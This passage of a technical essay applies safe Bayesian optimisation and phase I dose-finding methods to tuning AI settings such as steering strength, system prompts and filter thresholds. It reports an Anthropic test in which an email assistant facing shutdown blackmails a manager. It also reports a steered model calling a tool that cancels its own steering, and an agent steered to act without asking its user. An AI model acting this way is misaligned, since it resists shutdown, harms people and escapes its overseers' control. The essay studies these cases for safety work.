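The z-scale compares tests of one setting at one moment. If a machine had a 2.3 per cent chance of a violation in each of 30 independent rounds, the chance of at least one violation would be 50 per cent. Real searches often return to the same settings, so their rounds are not independent and the true figure is usually lower, though still likely to be well above 2.3 per cent.

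A team can limit the risk over the whole run by dividing it among the rounds. To keep the chance of any overdose among 48 patients below 5 per cent, it could limit each patient's chance to about 0.1 per cent, which gives a z of 3.08. With the flat prior and a 30 per cent target, a dose would then need 19 patients without toxicity to qualify.

SafeOpt's theory gives a stronger guarantee. If its assumptions hold, the true function stays inside its interval at every setting in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) points out that this probability comes only from measurement noise, since the function itself is fixed. SafeOpt's guarantee applies separately to each function that meets the assumptions, however unusual, whereas EWOC's holds only on average over the prior.

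The price is a much larger multiplier. One common formula is

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))),

where B is an upper bound on the function's norm, R describes the size of the noise, and γ is the most that the measurements so far could have revealed about the function. In most of the experiments by Fiedler and colleagues the norm was 10, so a valid β was above 10.

### The number nobody can supply

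The norm measures how large and how wiggly a function is, relative to the kernel. A single bump with the kernel's shape and a height of 1 has a norm of 1. But if the kernel gives two points a correlation of 0.99, any function that equals 1 at the first point and −1 at the second has a norm of at least 14. An engineer may know how fast a motor heats up, but Fiedler and colleagues went through the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would turn such practical knowledge into a number. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type methods in practice as long as it depends on a bound on the norm.

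Most engineers therefore ignore the formula and set β to a constant such as 2 or 3, according to Stenger and colleagues. To test how this affects safety, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of SafeOpt 10,000 times on every function. In the table, performance is how much the search achieved of the possible gain above the safety threshold, expressed as a share.

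| Version of SafeOpt | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of 2 | 4.0% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 89% |
| Norm assumed to be 2.5 | 0.9% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 89% |
| Norm assumed to be 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82% |
| Norm assumed to be 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 77% |

The versions that used a norm were supposed to keep the chance of a violation below 1 per cent. With a norm four times too small, the average violation rate over all functions was still within that figure, so this version would have met EWOC's standard, which is an average. It failed SafeOpt's own standard badly, because more than one run in eight broke the limit on one function. The correct norm prevented violations, but it made the intervals so wide that almost a third of the searches never started. When the norm was set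 to a cautious guess of 20, two thirds of the searches never started.

The kernel's length-scale also affects safety. In another experiment, Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt the correct norm but a length-scale four times too long, so the model expected too smooth a function. They report violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 per cent) on the worst function. At least one figure must be wrong, because the worst function can't have a lower violation rate than the average, but either would be far above 1 per cent. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length-scale made little difference to performance.

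A long length-scale is risky because the model then relies heavily on results at safe settings to predict what happens at distant, untested ones. The single-drug GP trial designs run the same risk because their length-scales are very long. Their rising priors offset some of it, but the designs could still fail to predict a sudden jump in toxicity near the top of the dose range.

Violations have also occurred on real hardware. Stenger and colleagues cite a study in which Wischnewski and colleagues attributed violations to badly chosen GP settings. Many safe-optimisation studies now fix these settings before the search, often with short length-scales. This avoids some errors, but Stenger and colleagues note that it isn't always clear how to choose the settings for a truly unknown function.

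### Using a limit on steepness instead

Fiedler and colleagues propose a method called Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), which takes the GP out of the safety test. The engineer supplies two numbers: the largest possible measurement error, E, and the steepest possible slope of the function, S. If a test gives a harm reading of y, any setting at distance r from it is safe when

y + E + Sr ≤ L.

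Suppose the limit on harm is 30, a test measures harm of 12, the measurement error is at most 3, and harm rises by at most 5 per unit of distance. The true harm at the tested setting is then at most 15, so every setting within 3 units is safe. The GP only decides which of the safe settings to test next. If both bounds are right, no test violates the limit, and the engineer can adjust β freely to improve the search.

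On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in only 0.02 per cent of runs and reached 91 per cent of the possible gain. But the experimenters had calculated the slope limit from the true function and added 10 per cent, which nobody could do with a real machine. Engineers can sometimes get a limit from physics or a detailed simulation, though Stenger and colleagues warn that this is not easy. Estimating it from the machine would require tests, which would have to be safe before the limit was known. Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO will find a good setting, and they suspect it would fail to explore on some unusual functions.

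LoSBO needs measurements with a small, known error, such as temperature readings, so it can't handle yes-or-no outcomes such as DLTs. If we treat each patient's outcome as a measurement of the DLT rate, the measurement is 0 or 1 while the true rate could be anywhere in between, so the largest possible error is 1. The left side of the test is then at least 1, and no dose could meet a limit of 0.3.

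*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) relaxes the assumptions about noise. The method draws many samples from the noise distribution and uses the largest as a bound. For a single function, about 460 samples are enough for 99 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of future errors will exceed the bound. The method draws more samples in later rounds so that the confidence covers the whole run. A computer generates these samples, so they require no real tests. The method also allows noise that has extreme values or varies between settings. However, it still needs the function's norm, and the engineer must know the noise distribution well enough to sample from it. For a DLT, the noise depends on the DLT rate, which the trial is trying to estimate.

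### Allowing a fixed share of violations

Zhang and colleagues drop the assumptions about the function's shape and accept a weaker promise in return. The engineer chooses a share α of rounds that may be unsafe, and the computer tightens or loosens the safety test according to how many have been unsafe so far. Their technique, online conformal prediction, keeps a running score e. After each round the score changes to

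e + η(v − a),

where v is 1 if the last setting was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, η is a step size, and a is a target slightly below α. The new multiplier is

β = Φ⁻¹((1 + e)/2),

with e first moved to the nearest value between 0 and 1 if it is outside that range. On the common scale, this is a cutoff on excess probability of (1 − e)/2. When e reaches 1, the multiplier is infinite and only the known safe settings remain.

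To make the total come out right over T rounds with a starting score of e₁, the target is

a = (Tα − 1 − (1 − e₁)/η)/(T − 1).

In a hypothetical run of 100 rounds with α at 0.1, η at 2 and a starting score of 0.9, a is about 0.09. Each safe round lowers the score by 0.18 and each unsafe one raises it by 1.82.

| Results so far | Score e | Highest excess probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.05 |
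| 2 safe | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 5 safe | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 safe, then 1 unsafe | 1.82 | known safe settings only |
| 5 safe, 1 unsafe, then 5 safe | 0.91 | 0.04 |

After two safe rounds, the test is about as loose as EWOC's, and after five it accepts anything with at least an even chance of being safe. The score also has no lower limit, so each safe round lowers it further and helps offset later unsafe ones. If the first 50 rounds were safe and the next five unsafe, the cutoff would stay at 0.5 through the first four unsafe rounds and tighten only after the fifth. The GP would predict a higher risk near the settings that caused harm, but not necessarily elsewhere. The guarantee allows this because it covers only the average rate of unsafe rounds, and five in 55 is within the ten allowed in 100.

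This might suit a system whose violations are mild and independent, but it is much less suitable where several violations in a row could do serious damage, because the score does not depend on their order or size.

The proof assumes that the starting settings are safe and that each round ends with an exact report of whether the setting tried was unsafe. For noisy reports, Zhang and colleagues have a more cautious version that keeps the violation rate below α with a chosen probability. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends the method to constraints that are never observed directly.

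A dose-finding trial doesn't get exact reports of violations, since one patient's DLT does not show that the dose is above the limit. The team could instead count each DLT as a violation, and the guarantee would then apply to the share of patients who have DLTs. But the proof requires a fallback that never causes a violation, and even the lowest dose of a cancer drug may cause some DLTs.

### Trial designs that borrow from this work

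Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, present SEEDA, a design that looks for the most effective dose within a toxicity limit. It uses confidence bounds and an admissible set, but its safety test is optimistic, whereas SafeOpt's is pessimistic. The model gives each dose a DLT rate of s^b, where s is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the dose and b is an unknown exponent shared by all doses. A larger exponent means lower toxicity. Before checking a dose against the limit, SEEDA adds a margin to the estimated exponent, so every dose looks safer than estimated. If the estimated exponent and the margin are both 1, a dose with an estimated DLT rate of 50 per cent is treated as having a rate of 25 per cent and passes a limit of 30 per cent.

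On the common scale, this corresponds to a negative z. The margin shrinks as patients accumulate. Shen and colleagues prove that the admissible set is unlikely to exclude a safe dose, and that unsafe doses are likely to drop out once there are enough patients. They also prove that the expected number of patients given unsafe doses stays below a fixed bound, however large the trial is. That bound can be larger than a whole phase I trial. For example, part of it alone is about 265 patients when there are five doses, δ is 5 per cent, both constants in the formula are 1, and the gap between the true curve and the toxicity limit is 0.5 on the exponent scale.

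SEEDA also begins by treating one patient at each dose, including the highest. Chien and colleagues argue convincingly that a real trial could not do this. SEEDA's safety constraint limits the average toxicity over all patients, so a trial would just meet a target of 30 per cent if it gave half its patients a dose with a 10 per cent DLT rate and the other half a dose with a 50 per cent rate.

SAFE-T, the design by Chien and colleagues for trials with different groups of patients, is much closer to SafeOpt. Its test is

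mean + ν × standard deviation ≤ Φ⁻¹(θ),

with the GP on a scale where Φ converts its values to probabilities. The multiplier ν comes from dividing the total risk equally among the patients after the start-up phase, as in the 48-patient calculation above. In the main simulations, the first three patients got the lowest dose. Up to patient 15, SAFE-T then gave each group the highest dose that passed, no more than one level above that group's previous highest. If the group had already tried that dose, the next patient got the admissible dose with the most uncertain toxicity, which is also how SafeOpt chooses. After patient 15, the design used expected improvement to look for the most effective admissible dose.

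SAFE-T's guarantee assumes that the true curves come from the prior, so, like EWOC's, it holds on average over possible drugs, not necessarily for each one. It also relies on a normal approximation to the posterior. Chien and colleagues found no theorem that gives a guarantee like SafeOpt's for a GP with yes-or-no outcomes.

When no dose passes the test, SAFE-T gives the lowest dose, and it stops the trial after this happens a set number of times. SafeOpt doesn't need such a rule because its starting settings are safe by assumption, whereas a phase I team can only presume that its lowest dose is safe.

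Insulin comes closer to SafeOpt's ideal conditions. People with type 1 diabetes inject it at meals, and the right dose varies from person to person. Too much can cause dangerously low blood sugar. *Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Krishnamoorthy and Doyle, 2022) presents a design that finds each person's dose separately, using a glucose sensor to measure both the benefit (a lower peak after the meal) and the harm. The design adds a penalty that grows without limit as a dose approaches the edge of the safe region, which keeps every choice inside it. If no dose looks safe, the design falls back to zero. Zero is safe only in that it can't push blood sugar too low, since the design treats high blood sugar after a meal as lost benefit.

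The main description uses a multiplier of 1, equivalent to an excess probability of 16 per cent, but the safety theorem and the full algorithm use one from the theory. In a simulation of ten adults eating three meals a day for three weeks, blood sugar fell just below the limit of 70 mg/dl on five of the 210 days. All five days came from two people, and nobody fell below 54, the threshold for severe low blood sugar.

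These patients were virtual, and the algorithm had far more data on each of them than a phase I trial could provide. Each patient took 63 doses, and the sensor showed how close each dose came to causing harm. A cancer patient in a phase I trial typically contributes only one observation, which records whether or not they had a dose-limiting toxicity.

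## Deciding what counts as the dose in an AI system

AI developers can usually collect far more data than a phase I team, often without putting anyone at risk. If a language model writes something dangerous in a closed test and only software reads it, nobody gets hurt, so the developer can try every setting without an overdose rule. For *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.42 million replies this way. For *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) ran 1,800 agent tasks in about 12 hours, using stored responses in place of real web searches and files.

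Constrained search matters when the answer depends on live users or real systems. Some outcomes appear only after release, such as safety-incident rates, user satisfaction and how often users stay with a product (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026, *Embedding by Elicitation*). Agents can also send messages and issue refunds, and a wrong tool call can do harm that a retry can't undo (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*). In both cases, offline tests can suggest a starting point and rule out the worst settings, as animal studies do for a drug, but they can't fully predict what will happen with real people.

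### Matching the parts of a trial

| In a trial | In an AI system |
|---|---|
| Dose | The value of a setting, such as steering strength |
| Cohort | A batch of conversations or agent tasks at that value |
| DLT | An output or action that the harm monitor labels harmful |
| Target toxicity rate | The highest acceptable share of harmful outputs |
| Efficacy | The share of outputs with the wanted behaviour |
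| Lowest dose | A value with an acceptable record, often the one in use |
| Stopping the trial | Going back to the value in use |

The harm monitor is whatever labels an output or action as harmful, such as a classifier, a human reviewer or reports from users.

Engineers can adjust many settings in an AI system, but the dangerous direction is rarely as clear as it is for a drug.

| Setting | Natural order | Does harm rise along it? |
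|---|---|---|
| Steering strength | Yes | Often, until the output breaks down |
| Sampling temperature | Yes | Unclear |
| Filter threshold | Yes | Yes, for a fixed set of replies |
| Agent permissions | Partial | Yes, if one set of permissions contains the other |
| System prompt | None | No direction to follow |

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next word. A higher temperature might make a model refuse dangerous requests less reliably, but it might also make any dangerous instructions it gives less coherent, so it isn't obvious whether raising the temperature increases or reduces harm.

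A content filter gives each reply a risk score and replaces the reply with a refusal if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold can only let more replies through, so the number of harmful ones that reach users can't fall. This relationship is more certain than the one between dose and toxicity for any drug. But developers rarely need a trial to choose the threshold, because they can use the same stored replies to work out what each threshold would have blocked. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) describes an offline search over filter settings and system prompts, which scores each combination on sets of malware, jailbreak and harmless requests. A live test would still help developers learn how users react to refusals, such as whether they reword their requests.

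Sets of permissions, like dose combinations in a two-drug trial, can be only partly ranked by risk. An agent that can read and delete files can do everything a read-only agent can, and more, but nobody can say in advance whether permission to send email is more dangerous than permission to run code. No published study appears to have measured how harm changes with an agent's permissions.

Steering strength is the closest match to a dose. It is a single number, zero means no intervention, and the developer can raise it in steps as small as needed.

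### What a dose of steering is

To build a steering vector, researchers usually collect a model's internal activations on texts that show some behaviour and on texts that don't, and subtract one average from the other. While the model works, they add a multiple of this vector to its activations at some layer:

h + αv,

where h is the model's activation, v is the steering vector and α is the strength.

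Values of α don't carry over from one model to another, so a starting dose from one model could be a large overdose in another. On two small models, Fan and colleagues found that one common way of building the vector needed about 20 times as much strength as another. On a third model, the same method needed less than a twentieth of the strength it needed on the first two. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) gives about 0.005 as a safe starting strength for all the models tested, while Yap used multipliers of 1 to 10.

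Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, correct for much of this by defining a steering dose d relative to each model. They add the vector

d × ρ × R × v/‖v‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector and R is the typical length of the model's activations on neutral text. The fraction ρ is the largest at which the model still writes coherent text whose emotional tone has detectably shifted. A dose of 1 is therefore the most that each model can take, and a dose of 0.5 is half of that. This makes doses more comparable, but the cap comes from coherence and not from harm, so a dose well below 1 could still be too harmful.

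### Curves that rise and then collapse

EWOC uses a logistic curve to model toxicity as rising smoothly with dose. Some theory supports a similar curve for steering. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that in a simplified language model, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength rises. They then steered eleven real models towards concepts such as joy, depression and evil, and had another model judge whether each reply showed the concept. The curves were mostly S-shaped, except in some cases where punctuation marks became the most probable next words and the output degenerated.

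Quality also falls as the strength increases. In the theory, when the strength is small, the loss in a model's ability to predict text grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the loss. At very high strengths, the output no longer depends on what the user asked.

As a result, the benefit curve usually rises and then falls. Fan and colleagues steered three models towards 150 concepts, using 50 prompts for each. As the strength rose, the share of replies that lacked the concept fell steadily, and the share that no longer answered the prompt coherently rose steadily. The share that included the concept and answered coherently rose and then fell. Averaged over all strengths, this share was only 11 to 23 per cent, depending on the model and the method.

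Smaller studies describe similar patterns. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026), replies became colder and more distant as the steering strength rose to 0.4, with some reversals. At 0.5 they became vaguer instead of more distant. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026), the induced feeling changed steadily with the dose, but at the strongest dose only 72 per cent of the replies were usable in one experiment and 77 per cent in the other. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* names three points on its curves: a flip point where behaviour changes, a sweet spot and a collapse point.

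The collapse also depends on the vector. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) steered two models of the same size towards or away from refusing requests, at every whole-number dose in a range. They lost between 2 and 41 per cent of prompts to degenerate output, depending on the model and on the examples used to build the vector.

Yap's experiment comes closest to the case of an agent that might do harm. Yap steered a 35-billion-parameter model towards autonomy and counted how often the agent asked the user a question and how often it used other tools, such as code execution and web search. Each row covers 50 tasks.

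| Multiplier | Questions to the user per task | Other tool calls per task | Tasks with no tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Suppose the harm to avoid is acting without asking. At a multiplier of 1, the agent asked slightly more questions than before, though this may be chance. At 2, it almost stopped asking, and running code went from none of its tool calls to 48 per cent of them. A developer raising the multiplier one step at a time would have had no warning from the number of questions at 1. The single-drug GP designs would probably handle such a jump badly because they have long length-scales.

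Other vectors gave different dose-response curves in the same model. With a vector meant to increase tool use, the agent made 1.5 tool calls per task at strength 2, not counting questions to the user, and 4.0 at strength 3. A vector for deference worked best at strength 2 and destroyed the output at strength 3 when applied throughout. Yap calls the useful range a therapeutic window and concludes that engineers would have to calibrate each trait separately.

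In the last row of the table, at a multiplier of 5, the agent did nothing and so did no harm. This is a problem for a dose-finding design because harm from actions can rise with strength and then fall to zero when the model breaks down. If a developer tested a very high strength and the harm monitor found no harm, the GP would then predict less harm at slightly lower strengths too. Developers could instead count both unusable and harmful output as failures. The combined failure rate is more likely to keep rising, as the share of incoherent replies did in Fan and colleagues' results.

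Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that produces the most of the wanted concept with an acceptable loss of quality. This is a form of constrained search, but the developer has to make the output degenerate to find the limit, which is fine offline but unacceptable with live users.

### Sharp switches and smooth averages

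Steering can also change a single reply abruptly. Wu and colleagues took a request that needed one tool and gradually pushed the model's activations towards those for another. The model's choice of tool switched in a single step, at a point that depended on the pair of tools and on the model.

The dose-response curve can still be smooth. A patient also either has a DLT or doesn't, yet a toxicity curve is smooth when patients tolerate different amounts. In the same way, if ten requests switch at strengths of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, the share that has switched rises by ten percentage points per step. But if all ten switch between 4 and 5, the share jumps from zero to 100 per cent in one step.

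Steering thresholds seem to be spread out in some cases and bunched together in others. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026), which studies steering in a type of language model that refines its text over many steps, reports that each example has its own threshold. A strength that works on the most resistant examples overshoots on others. Fan and colleagues found that some concepts changed gradually over a wide range of strengths, while others went from too little steering to too much within a narrow range. They also found that the useful range varied less between prompts than between concepts. This suggests that thresholds can bunch together for a given concept, which would make its curve steep.

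Researchers have used a method close to dose-finding to locate such thresholds. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) looks for the strength at which a judge gives a model's first attempts an average of 30 out of 100. Near that strength, most replies are either on topic or completely derailed, so single results are very noisy. The researchers used probabilistic bisection, which keeps a probability distribution over the threshold and tests next at its median. EWOC also tests at the median when α is 0.5. One would expect about half of such tests to fall above the threshold, which doesn't matter offline.

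Berg and Kaiser found a more gradual curve. They steered a model towards negative feelings and gave it a tool that cancelled the steering. The model called the tool on about 35 per cent of turns at the full negative dose and 21 per cent at half that dose, compared with about 7 per cent when the steering was in a random direction. An agent that can change its own settings may depart from its assigned dose, as patients in drug trials do when they stop taking their medicine, so the developer must record the dose actually in force.

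### Harm needs a measurement of its own

So far, most of these curves show the behaviour that the researchers wanted to change, and harm may follow a different curve. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) builds on the finding that steering for one purpose can weaken a model's safety training. Its method learns a direction that accounts for the damage and removes that direction from the steering vector while keeping the vector's intended effect, much as a chemist might alter a drug to remove a side effect. Where this works well, it could be better than finding the highest tolerable strength of the original vector.

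Side effects can also be hard to foresee. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* found that steering one family of models at a strength of 0.03 or more made them produce Chinese words that matched the target emotion. A safety filter built for one language might miss these words. The developer therefore needs separate GPs for benefit and harm, as in the two-drug designs, and a definition of harm broad enough to cover unexpected behaviour.

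Zero steering isn't always a safe starting dose either. The Decoder describes a test by Anthropic in which an AI email assistant learned that it was about to be shut down and found compromising information about the manager responsible. The unsteered model resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of cases. Steering it towards despair increased the rate, and steering it towards calm reduced it. If the harm limit were 10 per cent, the unsteered model would already exceed it in this scenario, and a developer would have to raise the strength of the calm vector to get below it. Whether more steering increases or reduces harm depends on the vector, so the developer must establish this offline before starting a live search.

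### Turning system prompts into numbers

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. Prompts can't be ranked from lower to higher dose. A Gaussian process (GP) needs some measure of how close two prompts are, and similar wording is an unreliable measure because adding the word "never" to a sentence can reverse its effect.

Lin and colleagues, who work at Meta, have a language model create one. Their method, ReElicit, repeats these steps:

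1. Show the language model the task, the prompts tried so far and their scores, and ask for a few features that might explain the scores, such as how strictly a prompt controls the format of answers.
2. Have it rate every prompt from 0 to 1 on each feature, without seeing the scores.
3. Make several such sets of features and keep the one that best predicts the scores.
4. Fit a GP to the ratings, and use an acquisition function to choose the ratings that the next prompts should have.
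5. Have the language model write prompts to match, rate them again, and revise them if they miss the target.
6. Test the new prompts and start again.

Lin and colleagues tested ReElicit on ten tasks, including school mathematics and logic puzzles. Each search could test 30 prompts in six batches of five, and received only each prompt's overall accuracy on hundreds of questions. ReElicit had the best average score or was statistically tied with the best on every task, and it matched or beat each of the four other methods in 78 to 85 per cent of runs. But the gains were often small. On school mathematics, for example, it reached 83.3 per cent, the same as one of the other methods.

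The search had no harm limit and took place offline. Adding overdose control would require more than a second GP to model harm. Nobody knows whether harm rises along any of the features, so the developer can't tell which end of a feature is safer to start from. The features also change between rounds, so a prompt can move closer to a harmful one in feature space even if its text stays the same. The prompt that the language model writes may also differ from the one selected using the GP, so the developer would have to apply the safety test to the finished text.

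The theory behind ReElicit also depends on a familiar unknown. If a prompt is within δ of the best score according to the features, its true score is within

δ + 2BLη

of the best. Here η is the error in the features, L describes how sensitive the model is to that error, and B is a bound on the norm of the true function, the number that SafeOpt's users can't supply. ReElicit can do without it because the worst result of an error is a poor prompt. A safety guarantee could not.

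Lin and colleagues warn that if a badly chosen score leaves out safety, fairness or privacy, an optimiser can improve the score by weakening them. They recommend human review and explicit tests for such losses.

### Reducing harm without limiting it

d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, search for settings that make a model less harmful. They vary five numbers and choose among three short system prompts that ask for safe behaviour.

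| Setting | Range | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.2 to 1.0 | How random the choice of each word is |
| Top-p | 0 to 1 | How much of the probability the candidate words must cover |
| Top-k | 0 to 100 | How many candidate words the model considers |
| Repetition penalty | 0 to 2 | Below 1 encourages repetition, above 1 discourages it |
| Maximum new tokens | 256 to 1,000 | The length limit of the reply |

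For each combination, the model answers the same dangerous request five times. A second model judges each reply, and the harm score is the share of replies it labels harmful. To count as harmful, a reply must be unsafe, relevant to the request and useful to the requester. Another program scores how closely the replies relate to the request. An evolutionary algorithm keeps combinations that do well on both scores, mixes and alters them, and repeats this for 15 generations of 20 combinations each, or about 1,500 replies per search.

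d'Aloisio and colleagues first tested four small models on 137 dangerous requests. The share of harmful replies ran from 2.9 per cent to 46.7 per cent. They then ran SafeTune on the worst model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, with two requests, one about building a fake banking site to steal passwords and one about making bullets for a printed gun. Over ten runs for each request, the tuned model gave significantly fewer harmful replies and more relevant ones, with large effects on both. The repetition penalty mattered most, and the best combinations always set it below 1.

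That last result may be partly an artefact. A reply that repeats the words of the request could score well on relevance and avoid the harmful label because it is not useful. The published example is more encouraging, since the tuned model suggested constructive alternatives, while the original model refused and then explained how to build the website anyway.

SafeTune minimises harm but does not limit it during the search, so it is not a dose-finding design. The algorithm can try a combination that is almost certain to produce harmful replies, and it needs some bad results to learn from. This is reasonable offline, but with live users the search could cause real harm.

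Five replies are also too few to establish that a combination is safe. With the flat prior used earlier for a single dose, a combination with no harmful replies out of five still has a 53 per cent chance of a true harm rate above 10 per cent. Each search used only one request, so a good score may not hold for other requests.

### An invented run with five steering strengths

The following example and its counts are invented. A developer wants to steer a customer-service model towards a more direct style and has five steering strengths to choose from. The developer will accept at most 10 per cent of replies being harmful, for instance by giving customers reckless advice. Each batch has 20 conversations with one reply each, and the harm monitor makes no mistakes.

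A GP design would draw thousands of possible harm curves. This example uses only six, so that a reader can check the arithmetic, and gives each the same probability at the start.

| Highest acceptable strength | Harm at 1 | Harm at 2 | Harm at 3 | Harm at 4 | Harm at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 2% | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% |
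| 3 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| 4 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| 5 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% |

The excess probability of a strength is the total probability of the curves on which its harm is above 10 per cent. The developer follows EWOC's rule with a bound of 0.25 and may not skip a strength. At the start, the excess probability is 0.17 for strength 1 and 0.33 for strength 2, so the first batch gets strength 1.

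None of its 20 replies is harmful. If the true harm rate at strength 1 is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)²⁰. That is 4 per cent on the first curve, 36 per cent on the second, 67 per cent on the third and 82 per cent on each of the others. Dividing each number by their total gives the curves new probabilities of 1, 10, 19, 23, 23 and 23 per cent. The excess probability of strength 2 is now 1 + 10, or 11 per cent, and that of strength 3 is 30 per cent. The developer moves up to strength 2 and repeats the calculation after every batch.

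| Batch | Strength | Harmful replies | Excess probability at 2 | At 3 | At 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 of 20 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.54 | Move up to 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 of 20 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.66 | Stay at 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 of 20 | under 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.52 | Move up to 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 of 20 | under 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.87 | Go back to 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 of 20 | under 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.81 | Move up to 3 |
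| 6 | 3 | 1 of 20 | under 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.84 | Stop and recommend 3 |

Four of the 120 replies were harmful. The desired style appeared in 3 of 20 replies at strength 1, 21 of 60 at strength 2 and 24 of 40 at strength 3, so the developer recommends strength 3.

Much of the confidence in that choice comes from the six curves. Strength 3 produced three harmful replies out of 40. Judged on those results alone, with a flat prior, it would have an excess probability of 0.40 and fail the test. After batch 4, a clean batch at strength 2 made strength 3 admissible again.

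The curves also assume that harm rises gradually, and the steering experiments give reasons to doubt that. Suppose harm is zero up to strength 3 and jumps to 40 per cent at strength 4. After one batch without harmful replies at each of the first three strengths, the excess probability of strength 4 is 0.17, so the rule allows it. The model predicts about one harmful reply in the next batch, but the true average is eight. Updating after every conversation would prevent most of this harm, because a single harmful reply among the first nine at strength 4 would rule that strength out. A phase I team often has to wait weeks for each result, but a developer whose harm monitor gives immediate results could update that often.

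## Correcting for harm that is missed, delayed or never observed

In the invented run above, the harm monitor worked without error or delay. Real monitors miss some harm and raise false alarms. Some harm appears weeks after the conversation that caused it, and some counts as harm only in comparison with what another setting would have done. The overdose rule still produces an excess probability in all these cases, but that probability can be badly wrong.

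### What a faulty monitor reports

Two numbers describe a monitor's errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it leaves alone. The share of all outputs that it flags is

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity),

which adds the harm it catches to its false alarms.

Suppose the harm limit is 10 per cent and the monitor has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.98. At a steering strength where 15 per cent of replies are harmful, the monitor flags 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.02, or 9.2 per cent, so the strength passes. At a strength exactly on the limit, it would flag 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 6.8 per cent, so the developer should limit the share of flagged replies to 6.8 per cent. Without this correction, a strength could have a true harm rate of almost 17 per cent and still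 pass.

More testing doesn't help. The table shows the excess probability for the strength with a true harm rate of 15 per cent, using the flat prior from the single-dose calculation.

| Replies tested | Replies flagged | Excess probability, uncorrected limit of 10% | Excess probability, corrected limit of 6.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 92 | 0.21 | over 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 920 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 |

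With the uncorrected limit, EWOC's usual bound of 0.25 rules out this strength after 100 replies, but only because there is so little evidence. The bound permits it after 1,000 replies, and after 10,000 the developer is almost certain that the strength is safe, even though it is unsafe. The extra data narrow the posterior around 9.2 per cent, which is the true share of replies that are flagged rather than the share that cause harm.

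A developer can also run the formula backwards to estimate the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to language models that grade other models' outputs:

estimated true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example this gives 0.072/0.48, or 15 per cent. Dividing by 0.48 also magnifies random error, so the developer would need nearly three times as many replies to get an estimate as precise as one from a perfect monitor.

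In practice nobody knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. The developer has to estimate them by asking people to label a sample of outputs. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, start from the same corrected limit and then lower it to allow for this uncertainty. If L is the harm limit and L′ the corrected one, a system passes when the monitor flags less than

L′ − z√(L′(1 − L′)/n + L²Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − L)²Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀).

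Se and Sp are the estimated sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of outputs that only the monitor has labelled, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the human-labelled sample. Setting z to 1.64 keeps the chance of passing an unsafe system at about 5 per cent.

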